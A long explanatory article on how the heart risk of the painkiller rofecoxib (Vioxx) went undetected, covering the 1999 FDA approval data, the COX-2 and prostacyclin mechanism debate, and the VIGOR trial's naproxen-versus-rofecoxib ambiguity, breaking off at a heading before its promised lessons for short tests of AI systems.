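# Rofecoxib (Vioxx): how its heart risk escaped notice, and what that means for short tests of AI systems

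## What was rofecoxib, and what was known when it was approved in 1999?

Rofecoxib was a painkiller that the American company Merck & Co. sold under the brand name Vioxx, chiefly for arthritis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999, and doctors prescribed it to about 80 million people worldwide. Senator Charles Grassley put its 2003 sales at $2.5 billion in *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the record of a Senate Finance Committee hearing on the drug. Merck withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004, after a three-year trial named APPROVe found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events in patients on rofecoxib as in patients on placebo. Merck had never before had to recall a drug in the United States, according to Berman's *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (2021).

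### The case for a new painkiller

Rofecoxib is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen, naproxen and diclofenac. The FDA (1999) explained in its public notice of the approval that NSAIDs relieve pain by blocking the body's production of prostaglandins, chemicals that play a part in pain and inflammation. The body makes prostaglandins using an enzyme called cyclo-oxygenase, which has two forms, COX-1 and COX-2. Most older NSAIDs block both.

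Older NSAIDs can harm the stomach because they block COX-1, an enzyme that is always active there and makes prostaglandins that protect the lining. A patient who takes an older NSAID for months loses some of that protection and may develop an ulcer, which can bleed or perforate. COX-1 also works in platelets, the blood cells that clump together to start a clot, so blocking it can make the bleeding worse. Gurkipal Singh, a rheumatologist at Stanford University, told the Senate Finance Committee that he and his colleagues had estimated that these complications led to over 103,000 hospital admissions and 16,500 deaths a year.

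Inflammation increases production of COX-2, which the healthy stomach lining does not normally make. Researchers therefore proposed that a drug that blocked COX-2 but not COX-1 would relieve pain as well as the older NSAIDs and do less damage to the stomach. Such drugs became known as coxibs. Merck set out the reasoning for them in *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), a briefing it wrote for the FDA's outside advisers after the withdrawal. Early tests in healthy volunteers were consistent with this reasoning. Stomach biopsies showed that older NSAIDs strongly suppressed prostaglandin production there, while rofecoxib did not.

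Rofecoxib's appeal was its safety. Singh pointed out that it relieved pain no better than the nearly 30 NSAIDs already on sale in the United States. Any new harm it caused would therefore have to be weighed against the stomach damage it was meant to prevent.

### The trials behind the approval

Merck applied on 23 November 1998 for approval of rofecoxib to treat osteoarthritis (the common form of arthritis in which joints wear down with age), acute pain such as pain after surgery, and period pain. The FDA approved daily doses of up to 25 mg for osteoarthritis and 50 mg for acute pain, according to the *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee* by the agency's statistician Qian Li.

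The evidence about rofecoxib's effect on the stomach came largely from two trials in which doctors looked for ulcers with an endoscope, a camera on a flexible tube. Patients on 25 or 50 mg of rofecoxib a day had significantly fewer ulcers than patients on 2,400 mg of ibuprofen. The FDA interpreted this result cautiously, because many people with ulcers that only an endoscope reveals recover without treatment and never have symptoms. A few patients on rofecoxib had suffered serious bleeding, and only larger studies could establish whether the drug caused fewer serious complications than older NSAIDs. Until those studies were done, rofecoxib would carry the same stomach warning as other NSAIDs.

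The main evidence on rofecoxib's heart risk came from eight trials in about 5,400 patients with osteoarthritis. Doses of rofecoxib ranged from 12.5 to 50 mg a day and averaged about 25 mg. Most patients in the comparison groups took diclofenac or ibuprofen, and six of the eight trials also had a placebo group. None of the trials was mainly about heart disease. Merck pooled the heart attacks, strokes and similar events that the trial doctors had reported.

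Because the trials differed in length, the number of patients is a poor measure of how much experience with the drug the trials provided. Researchers instead count patient-years. One patient-year is one person taking part for a year, or two people taking part for six months each. In the placebo comparison, 2,253 patients on rofecoxib contributed only 516 patient-years, an average of less than three months each. The 711 patients on placebo contributed 156 patient-years.

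The placebo group provides the background rate, which is how often an event happens in similar people who do not take the drug. The events of interest were thrombotic events, which are illnesses caused by a blood clot, such as a heart attack or an ischaemic stroke (in which a clot blocks blood flow to part of the brain). Four placebo patients had a thrombotic event over 156 patient-years, which is a background rate of about 2.6 events per 100 patient-years.

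Fourteen rofecoxib patients had a thrombotic event, a rate of 2.71 per 100 patient-years against 2.57 on placebo. The relative risk, which is the rate on rofecoxib divided by the rate on placebo, was 1.06. A drug with no effect on clotting should have a relative risk close to 1.

That figure is much less reassuring given its uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.34 to 3.23. The trials were therefore compatible with a drug that prevented two thirds of thrombotic events and also with one that tripled them. The doubling that APPROVe found five years later lies well inside that range. One event fewer in the placebo group would have raised the relative risk to about 1.4, and one more would have lowered it to about 0.85. The comparison included five heart attacks, three on rofecoxib and two on placebo.

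The *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* gives the figures for both comparisons:

| Comparison | Group | Patients | Patient-years | Patients with a thrombotic event | Rate per 100 patient-years | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With placebo | Rofecoxib | 2,253 | 516 | 14 | 2.71 | 1.06 (0.34 to 3.23) |
| | Placebo | 711 | 156 | 4 | 2.57 | |
| With older NSAIDs | Rofecoxib | 3,357 | 1,657 | 34 | 2.05 | 0.92 (0.50 to 1.67) |
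| | Older NSAIDs | 1,564 | 706 | 16 | 2.27 | |

The comparison with older NSAIDs was larger, and its interval excludes a doubling of risk relative to those drugs. But it could not provide a background rate, because the older drugs might also affect the heart. Some researchers already suspected that certain NSAIDs protected the heart by hindering clotting. The result was therefore somewhat reassuring for a patient choosing between rofecoxib and ibuprofen, but less useful for one choosing between rofecoxib and no NSAID.

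Osteoarthritis often needs treatment for many years, but few patients had taken rofecoxib for long when it was approved. Of the 3,357 rofecoxib patients in the NSAID comparison, 1,169 were still under observation at six months and 786 at twelve. Thirteen of the 34 rofecoxib patients with a thrombotic event had it in the first two months, when most people were still taking part. Between the eighth and twelfth months, Merck's chart shows three more events on rofecoxib and four more on the older drugs, too few to show whether the risk changed with time. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told the Senate Finance Committee that by the time of approval, 371 patients had taken 12.5 mg for a year or more and 381 had taken 25 mg for that long. These were the two doses intended for long-term use.

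The trial patients were also healthier than many of the people who later took the drug. About 8% had a history of symptomatic disease from narrowed arteries. Psaty cited a later observational study in which 42% of rofecoxib users had a history of major cardiovascular disease. The two definitions may not match exactly, but the difference in definitions can't explain much of such a large gap.

Another weakness of the trials was that they recorded events based on the judgement of the doctors at each site, who worked in different countries and specialties. A more reliable method is to count adjudicated events, which are events confirmed by a committee that does not know which treatment the patient took. Merck set up such committees in the second half of 1998, too late for the eight osteoarthritis trials. In VIGOR, a trial against naproxen that began in January 1999, doctors reported possible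 thrombotic events in 96 patients, but the committees confirmed them in only 64.

### What the FDA's reviewers wrote

Maria Lourdes Villalba was the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application. In her 1999 review, which Senator John Breaux later read from at the Senate Finance Committee hearing, she described a "theoretical concern" that patients on a COX-2 inhibitor might have more clotting events than patients on drugs that block both COX enzymes. The concern came from laboratory findings, included in Merck's application, that coxibs lower the body's output of prostacyclin, a substance that discourages clotting. She wrote that the available data made it "impossible to answer with complete certainty" whether the risk was higher, and that a larger database would be needed.

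According to Psaty, Villalba also observed in the review that thrombotic events were more frequent on rofecoxib than on placebo in the six-week studies. Psaty put the increase at threefold. Merck's relative risk of 1.06 came from a different set of data, which pooled all the periods in which patients took either rofecoxib or placebo. With so few events, a threefold difference in a subset can easily disappear in the total. Such a difference can arise by chance when the drug is harmless, but pooling can just as easily obscure a real one.

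Trade newsletters later reported the same doubts from the review documents. The Pink Sheet Daily's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review* reported that the reviewers found it hard to draw meaningful conclusions because there were few events and patients had taken different doses for different lengths of time. Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Questioned In Original NDA, Review Docs Show* noted that the reviewers saw a need for more studies.

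The FDA's leadership described the evidence differently after the withdrawal. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of its Office of New Drugs, testified in November 2004 that the original safety database included about 5,000 patients on rofecoxib and "did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke". Merck likewise wrote in its 2005 briefing that the data did not support the theory that coxibs might cause clots. Both statements fairly describe the pooled totals, but neither is evidence that the drug was safe for the heart. Trials of this size could easily have missed a substantial increase in risk, as Villalba had written before the approval.

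Singh, who read internal Merck documents that the committee supplied, testified that in November 1996 the company's scientists were considering whether rofecoxib would look worse than other painkillers in a trial. They reasoned that other NSAIDs might prevent some heart attacks by acting on platelets, while rofecoxib would not. This concern was about a missing benefit, and Singh acknowledged that nobody then knew that rofecoxib itself might cause heart attacks. He also described a 1998 analysis by Doug Watson that found signs that serious heart problems were more common in people taking rofecoxib than in people taking no drug. To Singh's knowledge, Merck never made the analysis public. However, Watson took the comparison patients from other Merck studies, so differences between the groups of patients could have produced some or all of the gap.

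### The decision to approve

The FDA gave rofecoxib a priority review, which takes six months, because the drug might offer an important advantage over existing ones. Kweder said that the FDA holds such drugs to the same standards as any other. On 20 April 1999 the agency's Arthritis Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, concluded that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA approved it a month later.

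Robert DeLap, who signed the approval letter for the FDA, wrote that Merck had shown the drug to be "safe and effective for use as recommended in the enclosed labeling text". He warned that the FDA would treat an advertisement as false or misleading if it suggested that sparing COX-1 made the drug safer than the trials had shown, or if it claimed, without proper studies, that the drug caused fewer serious stomach events than other NSAIDs. He deferred Merck's studies in children until December 2000 and did not ask for a trial of the drug's effects on the heart.

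Speakers at the 2004 hearing disagreed about whether the FDA should have waited. Singh saw no urgent need for the drug, because many other painkillers were available. One was Celebrex, a coxib that had reached the American market about six months earlier without the same warning signs. Senator Don Nickles argued that slower approvals can also lead to deaths, and he guessed that drugs like rofecoxib had saved some lives by preventing stomach bleeding. His argument carries weight if the drug does prevent serious bleeding. In May 1999 that was still a hope based on endoscopy, and VIGOR, the trial that would test it, was already under way.

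### Timeline, 1998 to 2004

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 1998 | Merck set up independent committees to confirm thrombotic events in future trials | *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* |
| 23 November 1998 | Merck applied for approval of rofecoxib | FDA |
| 6 January 1999 | The first patient joined VIGOR | *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* |
| 20 April 1999 | The FDA's outside advisers considered the application | Kweder |
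| 20 May 1999 | The FDA approved the drug, which went on sale four days later | Berman |
| February 2000 | APPROVe began to enrol patients | Senate Finance Committee |
| March 2000 | Merck received the first VIGOR results, with more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen | *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* |
| 23 November 2000 | *The New England Journal of Medicine* published VIGOR | Berman |
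| February 2001 | The FDA's advisers discussed the VIGOR results | Senate Finance Committee |
| 11 April 2002 | The drug's label changed to include the VIGOR findings on the heart | Senate Finance Committee |
| 27 September 2004 | Merck contacted the FDA about the decision to halt APPROVe | Kweder |
| 30 September 2004 | Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide | Berman |

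## How can a painkiller that blocks COX-2 cause heart attacks?

The leading explanation is that rofecoxib lowered prostacyclin, a substance that discourages clotting, without changing thromboxane, which encourages it. Most heart attacks begin at a plaque, a fatty deposit in the wall of an artery that supplies the heart. When a plaque ruptures, platelets stick to the damaged spot and clump together, and the resulting clot can block the artery. Platelets make thromboxane, which encourages the clumping and narrows blood vessels. Prostacyclin has the opposite effects. *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system* recounts that John Vane discovered it in 1976 as a product of blood vessels.

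### Thromboxane and prostacyclin

Thromboxane and prostacyclin both start as arachidonic acid, a fat that cells release from their membranes. *Widening the Prostacyclin Paradigm* (Vinokurova, Lopes-Pires and colleagues, 2023) describes how COX-1 or COX-2 turns this fat into an unstable intermediate, which another enzyme turns into the final product. That second enzyme varies by cell type. Platelets use COX-1 and make thromboxane, but almost no prostacyclin. The endothelium, the layer of cells that lines blood vessels, makes large amounts of prostacyclin.

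Aspirin is good evidence that this balance matters in people. It permanently disables the COX-1 in platelets, which have no nucleus and so cannot make more of the enzyme. Even 81 mg a day stops nearly all thromboxane production in platelets, and aspirin lowers the risk of thrombotic events in people prone to them. For prostacyclin, *Cell-Specific Gene Deletion Reveals the Antithrombotic Function of COX1* (Mitchell, Shala and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work linking inherited faults in the human prostacyclin receptor to a higher risk of clots in diseased arteries.

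An older NSAID blocks both COX-1 and COX-2, so it lowers both thromboxane and prostacyclin. A coxib does not stop platelets from making thromboxane, which promotes clotting. If COX-2 supplies much of the prostacyclin that protects arteries, a coxib reduces that protection and makes clotting more likely.

### The studies in volunteers

When Merck began its osteoarthritis trials in June 1995, researchers expected coxibs to lack aspirin's protective effect, but nobody had suggested that they might cause clots. Endothelial cells contain plenty of COX-1, and researchers had found COX-2 in them only in laboratory cultures that imitated disease or the force of flowing blood. Blocking COX-2 therefore seemed unlikely to affect prostacyclin much.

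Two studies by pharmacologist Garret FitzGerald's group at the University of Pennsylvania changed that view. The rofecoxib study, which Merck helped fund, was mainly about the kidneys. For two weeks, 36 healthy older adults took 50 mg of rofecoxib once a day, 50 mg of the older NSAID indomethacin three times a day, or placebo. Both drugs reduced the amount of a prostacyclin breakdown product in urine, but only indomethacin reduced thromboxane production by platelets.

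The other study, *Systemic Biosynthesis of Prostacyclin by Cyclooxygenase (COX)-2* (1999), tested celecoxib, the coxib sold as Celebrex. Volunteers took 100, 400 or 800 mg of celecoxib, or 800 mg of ibuprofen. Ibuprofen cut the thromboxane measured in blood samples by 95%, and celecoxib cut it by 7%. In a test that used arachidonic acid to make platelets clump, ibuprofen reduced the clumping by 83% and celecoxib by 12%. But both drugs lowered the prostacyclin product in urine. In the *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*, Merck put the fall at 50 to 70% across these experiments and described it as similar for coxibs and older NSAIDs.

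Other drugs also lowered prostacyclin, but coxibs did so while leaving thromboxane almost unchanged. FitzGerald's group concluded that COX-2 was a major source of the body's prostacyclin, and researchers proposed that at least some of this prostacyclin came from the endothelium.

The evidence for that last step was thin. A breakdown product in urine reflects prostacyclin from several organs, so it can't show how much the arteries of the heart produce. The volunteers were healthy, and the rofecoxib dose was twice the maximum for osteoarthritis. The studies measured chemicals and platelets rather than heart attacks.

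### How soon each route would cause harm

A coxib might cause heart attacks in ways other than reducing prostacyclin in the arteries. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005), the published report of APPROVe, also lists higher blood pressure, less stable plaques and reduced growth of new blood vessels. The main mechanisms would raise the risk at different times, so they are relevant to the usual account that rofecoxib's risk appeared only after 18 months.

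Clotting on an existing plaque would be the fastest route to a heart attack. Prostacyclin has a half-life of about two minutes, so the body has to keep making it, and a coxib suppresses production soon after the first doses. Someone whose plaque ruptures a week after starting the drug already has less protection against clotting. If this is the main route, extra heart attacks should begin within days, occur mostly in people who already have plaques, and stop soon after the drug leaves the body.

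Blood pressure would take somewhat longer. The kidneys contain COX-2 even in healthy people, and blocking it makes them hold on to salt and water. In FitzGerald's rofecoxib study the volunteers excreted less sodium during the first 72 hours, although their blood pressure did not change significantly. Merck's osteoarthritis trials, which were larger, did show an effect. The *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* gives the share of patients whose doctors reported raised blood pressure or oedema (swelling caused by fluid) in trials lasting six weeks to six months:

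| Treatment (daily dose) | Raised blood pressure | Oedema |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Rofecoxib 12.5 mg | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Rofecoxib 25 mg | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| Rofecoxib 50 mg | 10.1% | 9.5% |
| Ibuprofen 2,400 mg | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Diclofenac 150 mg | 3.0% | 5.0% |

After six weeks, average systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) had risen by 1.1 mm Hg on the lowest dose of rofecoxib, 5.1 mm Hg on the highest, and 3.3 mm Hg on ibuprofen. In APPROVe, too, the difference in blood pressure appeared early and then stayed constant.

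Extra fluid can cause heart failure within weeks in someone with a weak heart, and higher blood pressure adds to the risk of a heart attack or stroke for as long as it lasts. This kind of harm should therefore begin within weeks or a few months. An average rise of a few mm Hg is probably too small to double the rate of heart attacks on its own, though some patients may have much larger rises than the average.

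The slowest route would be through the plaques. If rofecoxib made them grow faster or rupture more easily, the risk would build up over months or years. It would also outlast the treatment, because plaques remain after a patient stops taking the drug.

Researchers did not know whether blocking COX-2 would make plaques worse. Plaques contain COX-2, and some researchers in the 1990s proposed that the enzyme helped to rupture them, in which case a coxib might prevent heart attacks. Later, *Endothelial cyclooxygenase-1 paradoxically drives local vasoconstriction and atherogenesis despite underpinning prostacyclin generation* found that in mice, COX-1 in the endothelium promotes plaque even though it makes most of the prostacyclin in arteries. A loss of prostacyclin therefore does not necessarily mean that plaques will grow faster.

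Rofecoxib could have caused heart attacks both by encouraging clots and by damaging plaques, in which case the risk would have risen at once and then risen further. If there was no added risk in the first 18 months, that would be hard to reconcile with clotting and would favour plaque damage. But to establish that there was none, a trial would need enough cardiovascular events in those months to detect an increase.

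### The dispute over where prostacyclin comes from

The explanation based on thromboxane and prostacyclin has a serious problem, because COX-1, not COX-2, seems to make most of the prostacyclin in artery walls. Merck's scientists came to suspect this from experiments on rabbits and dogs. Another group found that rofecoxib did not reduce prostacyclin products at small cuts on people's arms. *LC-MS/MS Confirms That COX-1 Drives Vascular Prostacyclin* reached the same conclusion using mass spectrometry, a precise chemical method, and traced COX-2 to sites outside the blood vessels. Vinokurova and colleagues note that blocking COX-1 stops prostacyclin production in isolated human arteries. COX-2 does not seem to contribute except during severe inflammation.

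On this view, the prostacyclin product in the volunteers' urine mostly came from outside their arteries, so its fall gave little evidence about the risk of an arterial clot.

One reply is that arteries lose their COX-2 once removed from the body, because flowing blood keeps the enzyme present. This has some support, since endothelial cells grown in a still dish make more COX-2 when fluid starts to flow over them. But Vinokurova and colleagues point out that cells kept under steady flow for a long time do not show the increase, and steady flow is closer to conditions in a living artery.

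A better reply is that removing COX-2 encourages clotting in living animals, wherever the prostacyclin comes from. Mitchell and colleagues tested this by breeding mice that lacked one of the two enzymes in particular cells. They damaged a neck artery with iron chloride and timed how long a clot took to block it:

- In mice without COX-1 in the endothelium, the main artery released about 75% less prostacyclin, and clots formed faster.
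- In mice without COX-1 in either the endothelium or the platelets, clots formed more slowly than normal, even though the neck artery had lost about 80% of its prostacyclin production.
- In mice without COX-2 in the endothelium, clots formed faster, but the neck artery made as much prostacyclin as before.

The result in mice without COX-1 in either platelets or arteries helps to explain why blocking COX-1 throughout the body can reduce clotting. The loss of thromboxane from platelets outweighs the loss of prostacyclin from arteries. The COX-2 result fits the standard account less well, because COX-2 protected against clots without supplying prostacyclin to the artery where the clot formed.

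The researchers then gave normal mice parecoxib, another coxib. An injection had not affected clotting after twenty minutes, long enough for existing prostacyclin to disappear. After five days of treatment, clots formed faster. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that COX-1 protects arteries directly, by making prostacyclin that restrains platelets, while COX-2 in the kidneys and certain other tissues protects them indirectly, through a mechanism they did not establish.

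The effect took days to develop, not months, which matters for rofecoxib because it makes an early risk in people plausible. The experiment does not demonstrate that risk, however. These mice had healthy arteries, and a chemical injury is a poor imitation of a ruptured plaque. The method that removed COX-2 from the endothelium also removes it from platelets and may affect other blood cells.

Recent studies have looked more widely for the missing step between blocking COX-2 and heart attacks. Vinokurova and colleagues found that fibroblasts, cells that build connective tissue, produce much of the prostacyclin in the lungs, and that prostacyclin from outside the endothelium also helps to prevent clots. They still consider it beyond doubt that COX-2 helps protect the heart. Vaja, Ferreira and colleagues (2024), in *Vascular and inflammatory biomarkers of cardiovascular events in non-steroidal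 anti-inflammatory drug users*, describe the mechanism as incompletely understood. They compared blood from 49 NSAID users who had a heart attack, stroke or similar event within a year with blood from 97 who did not. Those who had an event had more ADMA, a substance that makes it harder for blood vessels to relax and can be a sign of poor kidney function. But everyone in the comparison was taking an NSAID, so higher ADMA may simply identify people who were already at higher risk.

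The same paper describes further evidence against the idea that a drug is dangerous because it spares COX-1. Celecoxib was no worse for the heart than older NSAIDs in two large randomised trials, SCOT, which enrolled people without known heart disease, and PRECISION, which enrolled people at high risk. These results do not show that rofecoxib was safe, because celecoxib slightly lowered thromboxane in FitzGerald's volunteers and rofecoxib did not, and because neither trial had a placebo group. But they do suggest that blocking COX-2 carries some risk whether or not the drug also blocks COX-1.

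Two articles from 2026 are more sceptical. *Is there a link between non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and cardiovascular risk* notes that paracetamol changed the same substances in urine, yet nobody said it caused clots. This is a fair criticism of relying on urine tests, but it doesn't show that either drug is safe. *In Patients Experiencing Pain and Inflammation, the Use of Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* argues that NSAID use is more likely a marker of heart risk than its cause, since inflamed joints and heart disease often occur together. That could distort studies that only observe who takes the drugs, but it cannot readily explain the results of APPROVe, which randomly assigned patients to rofecoxib or placebo. The evidence that rofecoxib caused heart attacks comes from trials, and the dispute is about how it did so.

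### What the mechanism could tell regulators in 1999

The urine findings prompted the concern in Villalba's 1999 review, and the theory gave reviewers a specific harm to look for. The theory also suggested that patients with narrowed arteries would be at greatest risk, and that extra events might begin early in treatment. The evidence that rofecoxib raised blood pressure was firmer, because it came from patients and the effect grew with the dose. But at the doses meant for long-term use, the effect looked much like that of older NSAIDs, which doctors already accepted.

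Researchers could not have used the theory to calculate how many heart attacks the drug would cause, because nobody knew how to convert a 50 to 70% fall in a product measured in urine into a relative risk. Ibuprofen also produced a similar fall.

It was even unclear whether coxibs would raise or lower the risk of heart attacks. Merck gave three reasons for setting up its committees to confirm thrombotic events: coxibs might cause clots, some older NSAIDs might prevent them, and coxibs might protect the heart by keeping plaques from rupturing. If either of the first two were true, patients taking a coxib would have more heart attacks than patients taking an older NSAID. Only a comparison with placebo could distinguish these two explanations, and the one available in 1999 had too few events to do so.

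## What did the VIGOR trial find, and why did it not settle the question?

Merck ran the VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research) trial to show that rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen, an older NSAID. The trial showed this, but patients on rofecoxib also had about five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so the results could not show whether rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them.

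### How the trial worked

*Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported the results of the VIGOR trial. In the first half of 1999, doctors at 301 centres in 22 countries enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. They randomly assigned 4,047 patients to 50 mg of rofecoxib once a day and 4,029 to 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. The rofecoxib dose was twice the maximum approved for long-term use, while the naproxen dose was standard. The median follow-up was nine months, and the longest was 13. About 29% of patients in each group stopped taking their drug early.

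Merck designed the trial to persuade the FDA to remove the stomach warning from rofecoxib's label. The main outcome was a confirmed symptomatic ulcer, bleeding, perforation or obstruction in the stomach or the first part of the intestine. According to Li, the trial could stop only after at least 120 patients had a confirmed event of this kind, including at least 40 with a complicated event, and the last patient to join had been in the trial for six months.

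VIGOR's design did not specify a separate analysis of thrombotic events, such as heart attacks. Independent committees checked possible cases so that Merck could include them in a later pooled analysis.

Kweder told the Senate Finance Committee that VIGOR had no placebo group because patients with rheumatoid arthritis would have gone without pain relief for months, and many would have left the trial. She said patients could not take low-dose aspirin to protect their hearts because aspirin can cause stomach bleeding, which would have confused the main comparison.

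The rule against taking aspirin made a difference in heart attacks between the two groups easier to detect. Aspirin disables platelets whichever painkiller a patient takes, so it would have made the groups more alike. Without aspirin, only the naproxen group could benefit from any effect naproxen had on platelets.

### Fewer stomach events, more heart attacks

The two drugs relieved the arthritis equally well. Most of the safety figures below come from Li's review. The heart attack figures are the complete counts from *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), which three editors of *The New England Journal of Medicine* published five years after the original paper.

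| Patients with an event | Rofecoxib (rate per 100 patient-years) | Naproxen (rate per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk on rofecoxib (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed stomach event | 56 (2.1) | 121 (4.5) | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.64) |
| Complicated stomach event | 16 (0.59) | 37 (1.37) | 0.43 (0.24 to 0.78) |
| Confirmed serious thrombotic event | 45 (1.67) | 19 (0.70) | 2.37 (1.39 to 4.06) |
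| Heart attack | 20 (0.74) | 4 (0.15) | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Serious adverse event of any kind | 378 (14.5) | 315 (12.0) | 1.21 (1.04 to 1.40) |

The stomach benefit was real and fairly large. For every 41 patients who took rofecoxib instead of naproxen for a year, one fewer would have had a stomach event. The trial provided the evidence on serious complications that the FDA had lacked in 1999.

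The harm was similar in size to the benefit. Compared with the naproxen group, the rofecoxib group had 21 fewer patients with a complicated stomach event but 26 more with a serious thrombotic event. Patients on rofecoxib also did worse on serious adverse events of all kinds combined. Li concluded that there was "clear evidence" of more serious cardiovascular events on 50 mg of rofecoxib than on naproxen.

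Heart attacks accounted for most of the difference in thrombotic events. Yates (2002), a Merck vice president, later sent doctors a breakdown that showed 18 non-fatal heart attacks on rofecoxib and four on naproxen, but nearly equal numbers of ischaemic strokes (nine and eight). Deaths from thrombotic events were also similar, at seven and six. In the first four months, 17 patients on rofecoxib and nine on naproxen had a thrombotic event. The gap widened most after eight months, when the number of patients still being followed was falling quickly.

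Raised blood pressure led 28 patients to stop taking rofecoxib and six to stop taking naproxen. The difference fits the effect on the kidneys seen in earlier trials but probably does not explain the heart attacks. Bombardier and colleagues found only one patient who had both a heart attack and raised blood pressure recorded as adverse events.

### Why the trial could not separate the two explanations

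VIGOR measured how the two drugs compared with each other. To learn what either drug did to the heart, researchers also needed the background rate in patients like these. The relative risk of about 2.4 is a ratio of two unknown effects:

relative risk in VIGOR = (effect of rofecoxib compared with no drug) ÷ (effect of naproxen compared with no drug)

Many pairs of effects give the same answer. The rows below all fit the observed rates of 1.67 and 0.70 exactly:

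| If naproxen | the background rate per 100 patient-years would be | and rofecoxib would multiply the risk by |
|---|---|---|
| cut the risk by 58% | 1.67 | 1.0 |
| cut the risk by 25% | 0.93 | 1.8 |
| had no effect | 0.70 | 2.4 |
| raised the risk by 10% | 0.64 | 2.6 |

More patients would not have solved this problem, because a trial ten times the size would only have measured the same ratio more precisely.

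Borrowing a background rate from another trial would not have worked either. The osteoarthritis trials that preceded approval had a placebo group, but its rate was based on four events that no committee had confirmed, in patients with a different disease. That rate, 2.57 thrombotic events per 100 patient-years, was higher than in either VIGOR group, so using it as the baseline would have implied that both drugs protected the heart.

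A patient choosing between rofecoxib and naproxen needed only the ratio of their heart risks, not the reason for it. Berman records that Shari Targum, who reviewed the heart data for the FDA, wrote that naproxen "would be the preferred drug" on cardiovascular safety, whatever the mechanism. But the reason mattered a great deal to someone choosing between rofecoxib and paracetamol, or between rofecoxib and nothing, because rofecoxib was neutral for the heart if naproxen was protective and more than doubled the risk if it was not.

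### How protective would naproxen have to be?

If rofecoxib did not raise the risk of serious thrombotic events, naproxen must have prevented 58% of them, since the rate on naproxen (0.70) was 42% of the rate on rofecoxib (1.67). For heart attacks alone, it must have prevented 80%, since there were four on naproxen and 20 on rofecoxib.

Aspirin is the natural comparison for naproxen, because it protects the heart by blocking the same enzyme in platelets. Pooled results from large trials show that aspirin reduces heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths by about a fifth to a quarter in people who already have heart disease, and by less in people who do not. It reduces non-fatal heart attacks by more, up to about a third. To explain the difference in VIGOR, naproxen would have had to be at least twice as protective as aspirin. That would be surprising, since Merck itself described naproxen's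 effect on platelets only as similar to aspirin's.

VIGOR recorded few events, so the size of the difference between the drugs is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of thrombotic events was 1.39 to 4.06. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have to reduce the risk by 28% to 75%. The low end is close to what aspirin achieves. For heart attacks, the reduction would have to be 40% to 95%. The low end of that range is above aspirin's usual effect, though one large trial of aspirin in American male doctors found a 44% reduction. Protection by naproxen could explain the whole difference only if chance had also exaggerated the difference considerably.

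It is more plausible that naproxen protected the heart about as well as aspirin and rofecoxib also did harm. If naproxen cut thrombotic events by 25%, rofecoxib's relative risk compared with no drug would be about 1.8, with an interval from just above 1 to about 3. Later observational studies suggested that even 25% might be too high. HealthDay reported one that found a 25% reduction with naproxen, and *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (Graham, 2004) cited another that found no effect.

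### Merck's case for naproxen

Merck's scientists had already considered in 1996 that older NSAIDs might prevent heart attacks, so the company did not invent the naproxen explanation after seeing the VIGOR results. But by April 1998, as Psaty (2004) noted, they also knew that coxibs reduced prostacyclin, which gave them reason to expect more heart attacks on a coxib than on placebo. Both explanations predated the results, and there was no special reason to treat either as the default.

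Merck made its case to the FDA's advisers in a February 2001 briefing, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*, which has the same title as its 2005 briefing. It cited laboratory tests in which naproxen suppressed platelets throughout the interval between doses, much as aspirin does, while the other older NSAIDs tested had weaker or briefer effects. Patients on naproxen in VIGOR also had more bruises and nosebleeds than patients on rofecoxib. In Merck's other trials, rofecoxib had not produced significantly more thrombotic events than placebo or older NSAIDs other than naproxen.

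The platelet tests and nosebleeds are good evidence that naproxen hinders clotting, but they do not show how much it reduces heart attacks, which is what Merck needed to know. As Targum pointed out, no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the explanation.

The comparisons with placebo were Merck's best evidence. The most important came from two trials in elderly people that were part of a programme on Alzheimer's disease. Yates reported that, after a median of about 14 months, 21 of 1,067 patients on rofecoxib had had a serious thrombotic event, compared with 35 of 1,075 on placebo. That result would be very unlikely if rofecoxib doubled the risk in everyone.

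Still, these patients took 25 mg a day, half the VIGOR dose, so the trials could not rule out harm at 50 mg. More patients also died from thrombotic events on rofecoxib than on placebo, eight compared with three, although those numbers are very small. The osteoarthritis trials also used mostly lower doses, and their comparison with placebo was too imprecise to rule out a tripling of risk.

In early 2001, naproxen was therefore a reasonable but unproven explanation for part of the difference. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, later told PBS that Merck "really believed" naproxen was protective, while the FDA remained sceptical of any explanation until it had definitive data. By 2005 the agency had concluded that rofecoxib raised the risk of serious cardiovascular events compared with placebo (Jenkins and Seligman, *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal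 anti-inflammatory drugs*).

### The three heart attacks missing from the paper

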